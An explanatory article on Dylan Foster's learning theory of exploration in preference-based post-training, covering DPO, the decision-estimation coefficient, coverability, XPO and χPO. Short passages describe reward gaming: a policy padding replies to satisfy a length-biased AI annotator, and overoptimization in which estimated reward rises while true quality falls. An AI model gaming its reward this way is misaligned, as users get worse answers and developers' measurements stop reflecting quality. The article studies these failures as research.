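# Dylan J. Foster's theory of exploration in RLHF and post-training

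## Who is Dylan Foster, and why does exploration matter in training a language model?

Dylan J. Foster is a machine learning theorist at Microsoft Research. He studies learning from interaction: how a program should choose its own experiments, and how many it needs before it can decide well. Since 2024, much of his work has been on language models, especially post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model that has learned to predict text, using feedback on its answers.

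Foster finished a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Southern California in 2014, according to his fellow profile at Facebook Research. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Cornell under Karthik Sridharan, then did a postdoc at MIT with Alexander Rakhlin, still a regular coauthor. Microsoft Research lists him as a principal researcher in its New York City laboratory, based in the New England office. He won a best paper award in 2019 and best student paper awards in 2018 and 2019 from COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, according to Princeton University's *ECE Seminar* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in March.

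Before language models, Foster worked on a fairly wide range of problems. With Peter Bartlett and Matus Telgarsky, he bounded a neural network's error on new data using its margins, which roughly measure how decisively it classifies the training data (2017). He and four colleagues studied what logistic regression gains when the learner can use predictors outside the usual class of linear models (2018). His work with Vasilis Syrgkanis on orthogonal statistical learning (2019) dealt with problems that require first estimating a side quantity, where errors in that estimate could make the final answer wrong. With Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, he studied how a task's length, or horizon, affects imitation learning (2024). The bibliography site ML Anthology lists 61 publications by him, all coauthored. Several concern the decision-estimation coefficient, a general measure of how much exploration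 a class of decision problems requires.

### From preference pairs to a training objective

Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and shifts towards whatever earns reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) credits RLHF with better instruction following, safety and usefulness. It attributes strong gains in reasoning to a more recent variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check on the answer replaces human preferences.

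Foster's first algorithm for RLHF appears in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), on which he and Tengyang Xie are joint lead authors. The paper starts from the standard mathematical setup, most of which the later papers also need. A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some probability given the text so far. The product of these probabilities is π(y|x), the probability that the model answers the prompt x with the response y. Reinforcement learning theorists call a rule for choosing actions a policy, so the language model is the policy π. The base model, or reference policy π_ref, is the model from which post-training starts, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples.

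The feedback comes in pairs. The base model writes two responses to the same prompt and an annotator, human or AI, picks the better one. To turn those choices into something a model can maximise, Xie and colleagues adopt the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

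If the two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If the first response's reward is one unit higher, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is three units higher, it wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

One could now simply look for the policy with the highest average reward. In practice developers also want the model to stay near the one they started with, and the objective therefore has a second term:

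J_β(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new policy π produces. It is zero when π and the base model π_ref agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that the base model rarely produces. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps π closer to the base model.

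Early RLHF systems optimised this in two steps, first fitting an estimate of the reward to the preference pairs and then running reinforcement learning against the estimate. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the first step by a piece of algebra. If one could choose any policy at all, the best one for the objective above would be

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

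where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The reward is thus already implicit in the policy. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward Z(x) cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choices that contains only policies, and DPO picks the π under which the choices in the data are most likely. It minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

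−log σ( β log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ).

Here y₊ is the response the annotator preferred, y₋ is the other response, and σ(z) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)) maps any number to a value between zero and one. The loss falls when π raises the probability of y₊, relative to the base model, by more than it raises that of y₋.

### Passive and deliberate exploration

The model cannot learn anything from this loss about a response that never appears in a pair. Suppose a base model, asked to prove a certain theorem, writes a correct proof once in a million tries. For simplicity, assume there is only one correct proof, with reward 1, and every other response has reward 0.

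The formula for the best policy, π_β, multiplies the odds of the correct proof by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, and the best policy still writes the proof only about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and the best policy writes the proof 99.8% of the time. So with a small enough β the objective favours a model that proves the theorem, but the formula doesn't show whether training can find that model.

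The coverage coefficient measures how far such a policy is from the base model. It is based on the ratio of the probability that a good policy gives a response to the probability that the base model gives it, and a large value means poor coverage. For a policy that always writes the correct proof, the ratio is 1 divided by one millionth, or a million. Some papers use the largest ratio over all responses, and others use the average over the good policy's responses. The two agree in this case, but for a policy that writes the proof half the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, the largest ratio is about 500,000 and the average is about 250,000.

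A model can also collect fresh feedback as it trains. Online DPO, which Xie and colleagues use as their example, repeatedly fits a policy to all the pairs so far, samples two responses from it, gets a label, and adds the pair to the data. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because training finds new and useful responses only if the current policy happens to produce them. With the million-to-one proof, 10,000 pairs give about a 2% chance of seeing the proof at all, and it takes about half a million pairs on average to see it for the first time. Until then, every comparison is between two worthless answers, so the labels are random and give training no useful direction.

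Xie and colleagues prove a more careful version of this for a single choice between two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model with which online DPO fails for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. Failure means that, with a probability that does not vanish as β shrinks, every policy in those rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the objective. The bound is roughly 260 rounds at β = 0.02, about 134,000 at β = 0.01, and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

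The exponential arises for the same reason as in the proof example. The best policy can multiply the odds of the better response by an exponential in 1/β, so it can give that response nearly every time even if the response starts with an exponentially small probability. If online DPO samples the worse response twice, the two terms inside the loss cancel for every π, so the pair provides no information.

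This theorem describes the worst case. Its base model is constructed to make online DPO fail, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real base models resemble it. Several experimental groups had blamed the weaknesses of ordinary DPO on its fixed data, which lacks samples from the model as training changes it. The theorem shows that adding those samples, as online DPO does, does not always prevent failure.

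Deliberate exploration, which some of the papers call active exploration, means choosing responses because feedback on them would be informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so an algorithm cannot try them all and has to generalize from feedback on some responses to others. Reinforcement learning theory has general-purpose methods for this. According to Xie and colleagues, the most powerful ones need an infeasible amount of computation in general, and earlier attempts to adapt them to RLHF either had the same problem or assumed an unrealistically simple model. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss.

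### The case for exploration

RLHF uses far less data than pre-training, tens of millions of tokens compared with trillions, but people have to label it. Xie and colleagues regard the number of labels that existing methods need as a major barrier to new capabilities. Their theory therefore tries to improve data efficiency, measured by the number of labels a method uses.

They then observe that checking is often easier than producing. Many people who could never find a proof can follow one, and running a program against its tests takes less skill than writing it. If a model keeps proposing answers and a weaker judge picks out the good ones, the model might in principle surpass the judge. This is why they speak of "potentially super-human capabilities" from a process that relies on human feedback. But the judge can only pick from what the model proposes, and passive exploration is weak here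 because a model is unlikely to hit on a new and correct proof by chance.

New proofs were a distant prospect in 2024. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that by December 2026, AI systems and people working closely with them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models. These results show that AI can contribute to new mathematics, but not how much of the ability came from exploration during training and how much was already within reach of the base models, which is the question that interests Foster.

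In March 2025, Foster asked on Bluesky whether reinforcement learning, despite its breakthroughs in reasoning, "can discover truly new behaviors not already present in the base model". That summer he gave an invited talk, *Theoretical Foundations for Exploration with Language Models* (2025), at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. In the abstract of his Princeton talk a year later, he argued more broadly that training ever-larger models on passively collected data brings diminishing returns, and that further progress will depend on systems that gather their own data through interaction. He also wrote that methods that learn only from outcomes are limited by coverage.

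Foster's argument about exploration began outside language modelling. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), he attributed the success of systems that learned to play Atari games from raw images mostly to the ability of neural networks to generalise. He said that current algorithms "do not actually explore very deliberately" and arguably need far more experience than a person would, so he saw plenty of room for improvement.

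The same remark is also the best reason for doubt. If generalisation got deep reinforcement learning that far without deliberate exploration, it may get language models a long way too. In the proof example, every wrong answer received zero reward and the model had no other problems to practise on. Real training mixes easy and hard problems, and success on the easy ones can make a hard proof more likely before the model has ever written it. How much this helps has to be measured in experiments and can't be derived from a theorem about two responses.

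When a program does the checking, labels are cheap and the expense shifts to generating responses and running the checks. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this computational side in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They say researchers know little about how to explore efficiently with language models, and ask what a good base model can contribute.

### What "alignment" means in these papers

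Xie and colleagues introduce RLHF as a tool to "align language models to human values", and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi open their abstract with "Language model alignment (or, reinforcement learning)". The second wording is closer to what the mathematics covers, because in these papers aligning a model means raising its reward according to a given source of feedback. The typical guarantee is that the trained policy comes within some small ε of the best achievable value of J_β. This guarantee holds for a given reward r, which is whatever explains the annotator's choices.

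If the annotator is an AI model that prefers long answers, r rises with length, and a policy that pads every reply can meet the guarantee perfectly. If half the annotators like jokes in an answer and half dislike them strongly, Bradley-Terry represents this as a 50% preference and assigns equal rewards, which hides the disagreement. The proofs are still correct in both cases, but whether the feedback reflects what people want has to be shown separately.

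Exploration probably makes that task more pressing. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β because it lets the model move well away from π_ref and produce novel responses, which are the ones the annotator is least likely to have been tested on. Their examples of answers that are easy to check are proofs and programs. It is much less clear that a judge can recognise good medical advice or a good long policy memo when no one has seen one like it before.

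Foster has said little publicly about the wider debate over AI risk. His Bluesky posts from March to October 2025 announce papers, workshops and job openings, and he takes no position on AI safety or governance there, on the podcast or in the Princeton abstract. The closest he comes is a clause in the 2024 paper, where he and five coauthors describe the choice of β as "important for safety and reliability". They note that practitioners usually set it case by case.

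## How much exploration does a decision problem require?

Foster developed his theory of exploration on problems much simpler than language modelling. In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's medical history, and picks one of K actions, such as a treatment. It then observes the reward of only that action, so it never finds out how the other treatments would have worked for that patient. Its regret is how much less reward it receives over T rounds than if it had always picked the best action for each context.

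*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) starts with single-step problems and builds up to reinforcement learning, where a decision has consequences over many steps. Foster and Rakhlin regard the theory of single-step problems as essentially complete and the theory of multi-step problems as a frontier.

### From predictions to exploration

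A learner can use ordinary supervised learning to predict each action's reward from past rounds. If it then always picks the action with the highest prediction, it can get stuck, because it never retries an action that looked bad early on. The simplest remedy is to pick an action at random in a small share of rounds. This is wasteful because those rounds try hopeless actions as often as promising ones, and the standard regret bound grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

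SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020, uses the predictions to decide how much to explore. Every action except the apparent best gets probability

1 / (K + γ × gap),

where the gap is the difference between the highest predicted reward and the prediction for this action. The apparent best gets whatever probability is left. Suppose there are three actions with predicted rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and γ = 20. The second action gets 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20, the third gets 1/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.09, and the first keeps about 0.71. If the predictions are exactly right, this exploration costs about 0.056 in reward per round. At γ = 200 the first action gets 0.94 and the cost falls below 0.01.

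Abe and Long proposed this kind of rule in 1999 for linear predictors. Foster and Rakhlin showed that it works with any class of predictors, including neural networks. Their monograph uses a slightly different form, 1/(λ + 2γ × gap), and applies it to all K actions, with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. With 2γ = 20, the probabilities in the example are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10.

This form has a remarkable property. In every round,

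expected regret ≤ K/γ + γ × (expected squared prediction error),

where the error is an average over the actions the algorithm itself picks. The predictions may be badly wrong about actions it hardly ever tries, and the inequality still holds.

To see why, suppose the best action's predicted reward is lower than the favourite's by a gap g. The algorithm picks the best action with probability p = 1/(λ + 2γg), which may be tiny, so the prediction for that action may be too low by a large amount e. For any e, we have e ≤ (γ/2)pe² + 1/(2γp), and the last term equals λ/(2γ) + g. The best action's true reward exceeds the favourite's predicted reward by e − g, so the g's cancel and leave λ/(2γ), which is at most K/(2γ), plus a share of the squared error. The reward lost by exploring and the errors on the actions actually picked add at most another K/(2γ) and the rest of the squared error to the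 regret.

Over T rounds, regret is at most TK/γ + γ × Est, where Est is the total expected squared error. Increasing γ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The two are equal at γ = √(KT/Est), where the bound is 2√(K × T × Est). With 10 actions, 100,000 rounds and a total squared error of 14, this is about 7,500, or 0.075 per round. If the learner chooses among N candidate predictors, one of which is correct, Est need only grow like log N, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible contexts.

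SquareCB, an algorithm from this part of the theory, is included in Meta's Pearl library and in Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer. Foster and Rakhlin list documented deployments of the algorithm or its exploration rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

### Exploration as a game

SquareCB treats the K actions as unrelated, so the exploration it needs grows with K. This makes it unworkable for a language model, which has far too many possible responses. Once a learner generalises from one decision to another, the right way to explore depends on how the decisions are related.

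Optimism, the classical approach, picks the action with the highest reward that is still plausible given the data. Foster and Rakhlin give an example where it fails. There are about a million ordinary actions (2^20), one of which is best, and 20 special actions, each with an average reward of 0 or −1. Together, the special actions' average rewards encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary. A sensible learner tries each special action a few times, decodes the number, and stops exploring. An optimistic learner never tries the special actions, because their average rewards are known to be at most zero, and works through the million ordinary actions instead. Posterior sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, fails for the same reason.

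*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) replaced hand-made rules with a general one. Here a model M is a description of the environment, not a language model. For each decision π, which in reinforcement learning is a whole policy, M gives the probabilities of the rewards and of anything else the learner observes. The learner has a class 𝓜 of candidate models and assumes that one of them is true. It also has a reference model M̂, its current guess about the environment, which is unrelated to the base model π_ref.

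The decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC, is the value of a game. The learner picks a probability distribution p over decisions, and an adversary who knows p picks a model M from the class:

DEC_γ(𝓜, M̂) = min over p, max over M, of E_{π∼p} [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̂(π)) ].

Here f^M(π) is the average reward of decision π if M is true, and π_M is the best decision under M, so the first difference is the regret. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between what M and M̂ predict the learner will observe. It is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, where P and Q are the probabilities of an outcome under the two models. It is 0 if the predictions are identical, 2 if they have no outcome in common, and about 0.07 for a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. When no reference model is given, DEC_γ(𝓜) is the largest value over all reference models, including mixtures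 of models in the class.

The adversary looks for a model under which p does badly, but it incurs a penalty of γ for every unit of evidence that the guess M̂ is wrong. The DEC is therefore large when, for every p the learner could choose, some model in the class makes it lose a lot while giving it little evidence against M̂.

For K unrelated actions, the DEC is of order K/γ. When squared error replaces Hellinger distance, inverse gap weighting (the rule inside SquareCB) solves the game exactly in this case. If the learner could also see what every other action would have earned, the DEC would be at most of order 1/γ for any K. In the binary code example, the DEC is at most of order 20/γ, even though there are a million ordinary actions.

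Hellinger distance compares whole distributions because averages can leave out useful evidence. Suppose the best action's reward is always 0 or 1, with an average of ¾, while every other action's rewards follow a bell curve centered at ½. A learner that compares only averages needs many trials of each action, but one that looks at individual rewards needs only one trial of each, because only the best action gives exactly 0 or 1.

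### Estimation-to-Decisions

The DEC also supplies an algorithm, which Foster and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. Each round has three steps:

1. A supervised learning method takes all the data so far and returns an estimate M̂ of the environment.
2. The algorithm solves the game above with M̂ as the reference model, which gives a distribution p.
3. It draws a decision from p, observes the reward and any other feedback, and adds them to the data.

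The regret bound takes a few lines. In each round, add and subtract γ times the squared Hellinger distance between the true model and the estimate. Regret minus this quantity is at most the DEC, because the true model is one that the adversary could have picked, and p limits the damage from the worst of them. What remains is γ times the estimation error of that round. Summing over T rounds gives

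regret ≤ T × DEC_γ(𝓜) + γ × Est,

where Est is now the total estimation error in squared Hellinger distance. If the DEC is K/γ, this is the SquareCB bound again, and the best γ gives regret of order √(K × T × Est). For a finite class of models, a standard method keeps Est to the order of log|𝓜|.

The proof assumes that the model class contains the true model. It works for any feedback, including the record of a whole episode of reinforcement learning. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, but the DEC is at most of order H³SA/γ when the reference model comes from the class. The DEC accounts for the fact that running one policy gives information about others that pass through the same states.

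### What no algorithm can avoid

An upper bound shows what one algorithm achieves, though another could do better, while a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm.

The argument is easiest to follow for K unrelated actions, one slightly better than the rest. Over T rounds, any algorithm tries some action at most T/K times. Suppose that action's average reward were higher by about √(K/T), enough to make it the best. The random error in an average of T/K rewards is about as large, so the algorithm could not reliably detect the change and would still rarely choose the action. Its regret would then be of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT). With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, the algorithm tries that action at most 10,000 times, the increase in average reward is 0.01, and the regret is of order 1,000.

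Foster and colleagues extended this reasoning to any class of models. As in the argument above, the adversary in the DEC game picks a model that differs from the reference only where the algorithm rarely explores. The value of the game therefore limits how well any algorithm can do, and it also guides E2D. Foster and colleagues compare its role to that of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how much data supervised learning needs.

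When the upper and lower bounds match, a better exploration method won't help, and progress requires stronger assumptions or richer feedback. For example, when the reward is the output of a single artificial neuron with d inputs, the lower bound is of order 2^d, so even a small class of neural networks can be infeasible to explore.

The 2021 upper and lower bounds did not always match. The lower bound covered only models whose rewards were close to those of the reference model, and it required the reference to belong to the class, whereas the upper bound also allowed mixtures. For some classes, these differences make the gap between the bounds arbitrarily large. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removed both differences with a "constrained" DEC. Instead of penalizing the adversary for choosing models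 far from the reference, it allows only models whose expected squared Hellinger distance from the reference is at most ε². For the lower bound, ε is about 1/√T, roughly the smallest difference detectable in T rounds.

The change can make a large difference. Suppose a learner has T rounds and T² ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give ½. A special action gives no reward but reveals the best action with probability 1/√T. If T is a million, the learner needs to try the special action about a thousand times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the constrained DEC gives the correct regret, about 1,000, while the original bound gives about 32,000.

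The upper bound contains the estimation term Est and the lower bound doesn't, and which bound is accurate depends on the problem. If rewards are linear in d features, the lower bound is √(dT), but the best achievable regret is of order d√T. E2D matches this up to logarithms, because estimating d parameters adds a factor of about √d. For K unrelated actions, estimating all K rewards adds a similar factor to the E2D bound, but the lower bound of √(KT) is accurate, so the E2D bound is too large by that factor. Chen and colleagues (2024) developed more general techniques for this problem, but according to Foster and Rakhlin, no account yet gives matching bounds for every class.

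### The cost in computation

These results measure rounds of interaction, not running time. SquareCB needs only one call to the prediction method per round and a little arithmetic for each action. In general, E2D has to solve a game every round over all distributions on decisions and all models in the class. Nobody has an efficient way to do this for large neural networks.

Part of the obstacle may be permanent. Foster and Rakhlin cite reinforcement learning problems that a learner can solve with few interactions but not, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, in a reasonable amount of computing time. They concede that provably efficient exploration methods for reinforcement learning "have not made their way into practice in any robust form". They suggest that learning to act from nothing but a class of candidate functions may be too hard, and they see pre-trained models as the most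 important way so far to make the problem easier.

### Coverability

The DEC applies to every class of models, but it can be hard to calculate. Tengyang Xie, Foster, Yu Bai, Nan Jiang and Sham Kakade proposed a simpler condition, coverability, in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Coverability also appears in the guarantee for XPO.

The coverage coefficient compares a good policy with one particular source of data, such as the base model. Coverability asks how well the best possible source could do for all policies in a class Π at once:

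C_cov(Π) = min over μ, max over π in Π, max over z, of d^π(z) / μ(z).

Here d^π(z) is the probability that policy π produces the outcome z, and μ is any probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model answering a fixed prompt, z is a response. In a problem with many steps, z is a state and an action, each step has its own μ, and C_cov is the largest of the per-step values.

The best μ gives each outcome a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it, so C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. Suppose 1,000 policies behave identically 99% of the time, and each produces a response unique to it the other 1% of the time. The sum is 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01, or about 11, however many responses are possible.

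The learner never has to find μ, which appears only in the proof. Call an outcome z unfamiliar as long as the policies played so far have given it a total probability below C_cov × μ(z). By definition, each new policy adds at most C_cov × μ(z), so the total is at most twice that amount when z stops being unfamiliar. Summing over all outcomes shows that the learner should expect to encounter unfamiliar ones at most 2C_cov times. In the example, that is about 22 times, even over a million rounds. For the remaining outcomes, the past data already covers what the current policy does, so a prediction that fits that data will be reasonably accurate.

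An optimistic learner plays the policy that looks best under the most favourable predictions still consistent with its data. It loses reward only where those predictions are wrong, and playing the policy there gives it the data to correct them. For problems with H steps, Xie, Foster and their coauthors proved that GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm, has regret of order H√(C_cov × T × log|𝓕|), up to logarithmic factors, where 𝓕 is the class of functions it uses to predict future reward. They assume Bellman completeness, meaning that looking one step ahead with any function in 𝓕 gives another function in 𝓕. GOLF has the same computational problem, because it has to search all the functions that fit the data.

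Coverability also depends on the class of policies. If the class has one policy for each of a million candidate proofs, and each policy always writes that proof, then C_cov is a million and the guarantee is no better than trying the proofs one at a time.

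## Can preference training be changed so that a model explores?

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward ½. At β = 0.01, their base model gives the good response about four times in a million. The policy class contains only the base model and the best policy for J_β, which gives the good response almost every time.

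Training starts from the base model, so nearly every pair contains the mediocre response twice and provides no information. With about 37% probability, this continues for all of the theorem's roughly 134,000 rounds, and the policy's value stays about 3/8 below the best possible.

In the proof, the base model and the best policy fit the data equally well, and Xie and colleagues assume that the learner picks the base model. This assumption seems to match real training, which starts at the base model and moves only where the loss has a slope, because the loss here is flat. However, a learner that broke the tie the other way would find the best policy at once.

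### How XPO works

XPO adds a term that breaks such ties in favour of exploration. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a prompt and draw one response from the current policy and one from the base model.
2. Ask the annotator which is better and add the pair to the data.
3. Find the policy π that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ) + (DPO loss over all pairs so far),

where ỹᵢ is the base model's response to the prompt xᵢ in round i. At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy scores best on validation data.

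The number α sets how strongly XPO explores. The new sum is smaller when π gives the base model's responses less probability, so minimising it moves probability elsewhere. In the two-response problem, the log-probability of the mediocre response is about 0 under the base model and about −37.5 under the best policy. The two have equal DPO losses after the first round, so the new sum makes XPO switch to the best policy. XPO then draws the good response, which beats the mediocre one 62% of the time. The best policy implies this rate and the base model implies 50%, so the new labels give the best policy a lower DPO loss. If the rare response had been no better, the labels would have given the best policy a higher DPO loss, and with a small α this would have outweighed the new sum.

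Why this amounts to optimism is less obvious. The algebra behind DPO expresses the reward as β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is also the highest value of J_β that any policy can reach on the prompt x. Call it V(x), and the equation becomes

β log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x).

If a base-model response has a fixed reward, a policy that gives it less probability must have a larger V(x) for the equation to hold. Lowering the probability of base-model responses therefore selects, among the policies that fit the labels, those that imply the highest achievable value, as an optimistic learner would. GOLF needs an infeasible search to do this, but XPO only adds one term to a loss that developers already know how to differentiate.

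The second response has to come from the base model or another fixed source, not from the current policy. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if the base model has good coverage.

### The guarantee and its price

To come within ε of the best value of J_β, XPO needs about

C_cov(Π) × log|Π| / ε²

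labelled pairs, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the range of rewards. The base model's coverage doesn't appear. In the two-response problem, coverability is at most 2, while the coverage coefficient at β = 0.01 is about 268,000. For the 1,000 policies with a coverability of 11, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7,600 pairs.

The theorem assumes that the class Π contains the best policy. For a language model, this means that some setting of its weights reproduces that policy exactly. The theorem also assumes that no policy in the class changes the probability of any response by more than a factor of exp(V_max/β), where V_max is a constant that developers can measure and control. Alone, this second assumption only limits coverability to about exp(V_max/β), which gives no better guarantee than passive exploration. The result is useful if the coverability of the class is far lower,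 but the paper gives no such bound for neural language models.

Transitions must be deterministic, as they are when a model writes a single answer, where adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. This condition fails for an agent whose next input comes from an unpredictable user or tool, and Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO loss suits such problems without further changes.

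Step 3 also has to find the true minimum. The exploration term makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may settle on a poor solution. The objective becomes convex for large β, but exploration matters when β is small, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved in 2025 that methods of this kind have no efficient implementation in general.

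The number of pairs also grows with the range of rewards, R_max, as exp(4R_max). This factor is about 55 for a range of 1 and about 485 million for a range of 5, where the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues called this exponential growth an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential scaling is avoidable, and traced it to comparisons with much weaker responses. Suppose two answers have rewards 9 and 10 units above a typical base-model answer. They beat that answer 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart this way takes tens of thousands of labels. If they are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, which takes far fewer labels to detect.

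Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In the first stage, the second response comes from the base model, and in each later stage it comes from the policy that the previous stage produced. Each stage has to improve on its opponent by only a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough. The bonus also now rewards a high implied win rate against the opponent instead of a high implied value. The number of labels now grows as d × R_max⁷ / ε², where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. When R_max is 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000. Chen and colleagues also assume exact minimisation, so the computational problem remains.

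### Tests on language models

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tried XPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They ran three iterations with a large batch of prompts in each, and a second model supplied the preferences. The control was iterative DPO, the same procedure with α = 0. XPO scored higher than iterative DPO on two chat benchmarks, by 29.35 to 27.33 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and by 27.2 to 24.9 on Arena-Hard. The base model had scored about 9 on both.

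Xie and colleagues warned that the random seed alone can change these win rates by up to 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gap. Dong and colleagues had also done well with a cruder form of exploration. They trained a model on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, which took four times as many responses as XPO, and it scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

The experiment tested a modified version of the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, and α fell from 0.00001 to 0.000005 and then to zero, so the third iteration used the ordinary DPO loss. β was 0.1, which is slightly too large for the failure theorem to apply, although real rewards may vary more widely than those in the theorem's example, which range from ½ to 1.

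Chen and colleagues later compared the methods on the same kind of model, again over three iterations. On AlpacaEval 2, iterative DPO scored 36.10, XPO 38.23 and SE-POPO 40.12. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, XPO was slightly below DPO, at 8.21 against 8.28. Chen and colleagues put more weight on new prompts from the training distribution, judged by the training preference model, where XPO led DPO by only 73.0% to 72.4%. They also used DPO without a bonus to test where the second response should come from. Between the second and third iterations, the win rate over the base model rose from 87% to 91% when both responses came from the current policy, but only to 89% when one came from the base model. This favours the shortcut in the 2024 experiment over the sampling rule in the theorem.

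Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no obvious reason to favour XPO over DPO, so XPO's second lead of about two points on AlpacaEval 2 is some evidence, though weak, that the bonus helps. It is hardly any evidence about new capabilities, because chat benchmarks aren't designed to test for responses that the base model almost never gives.

VPO, by Cen and colleagues, and SELM, by Zhang and colleagues, were published at the same time as XPO and also add an optimistic bonus to DPO. Both groups reported gains. According to Xie and colleagues, the guarantee for VPO covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, while SELM has no proven bound on the number of labels it needs.

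Later theoretical papers found problems with this family of methods. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) constructs a case in which VPO explores inefficiently because its bonus follows the uncertainty about how each response compares with a fixed calibration policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that one version of the bonus has no effect if a developer adds it while fitting a separate reward model and then optimises the policy against that model. The possible policies are the same as without the bonus. This is because the bonus, when rewritten in terms of the policy, is the logarithm of a sum of probabilities that equals 1, so it is always zero.

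XPO's own term doesn't cancel like this, because it averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average. Up to a constant, it rewards a large KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in J_β. It therefore pushes the policy away from the base model's usual responses without favouring any particular new ones. Which responses gain probability depends on the policy class, and some of the gain may go to longer answers. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, XPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's, a difference they attribute to the bonus.

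### When the data are fixed

Exploration needs an annotator who can judge new responses. A developer with only a fixed set of pairs must instead guard against responses that may look good only because the data contain nothing against them. Training towards such responses leads to overoptimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Reinforcement learning theory addresses this with pessimism, which treats responses that the data cover poorly as worse than they look.

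Several groups proposed flipping the sign of XPO's extra term to get pessimism. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan, Foster and colleagues (2025) proved that this can fail unless the policy class meets a convexity condition that is unrealistic for language models. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization.

Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KL penalty averages log z, while the average coverage coefficient averages z itself. For a policy that writes the million-to-one proof half the time, the coefficient is about 250,000, but the proof adds only about 6.6 to the KL. The coverage coefficient, rather than the KL, limits the damage from a bad reward estimate. If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's responses is ε, the average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as ε times the square root of the coverage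 coefficient, which is 500ε in this example.

The χPO algorithm penalises the coverage coefficient as well as the KL. It replaces log z with z + log z in the DPO loss and clips extreme values. The logarithm is still needed because a penalty on coverage alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the algebra that turns rewards into policies no longer works.

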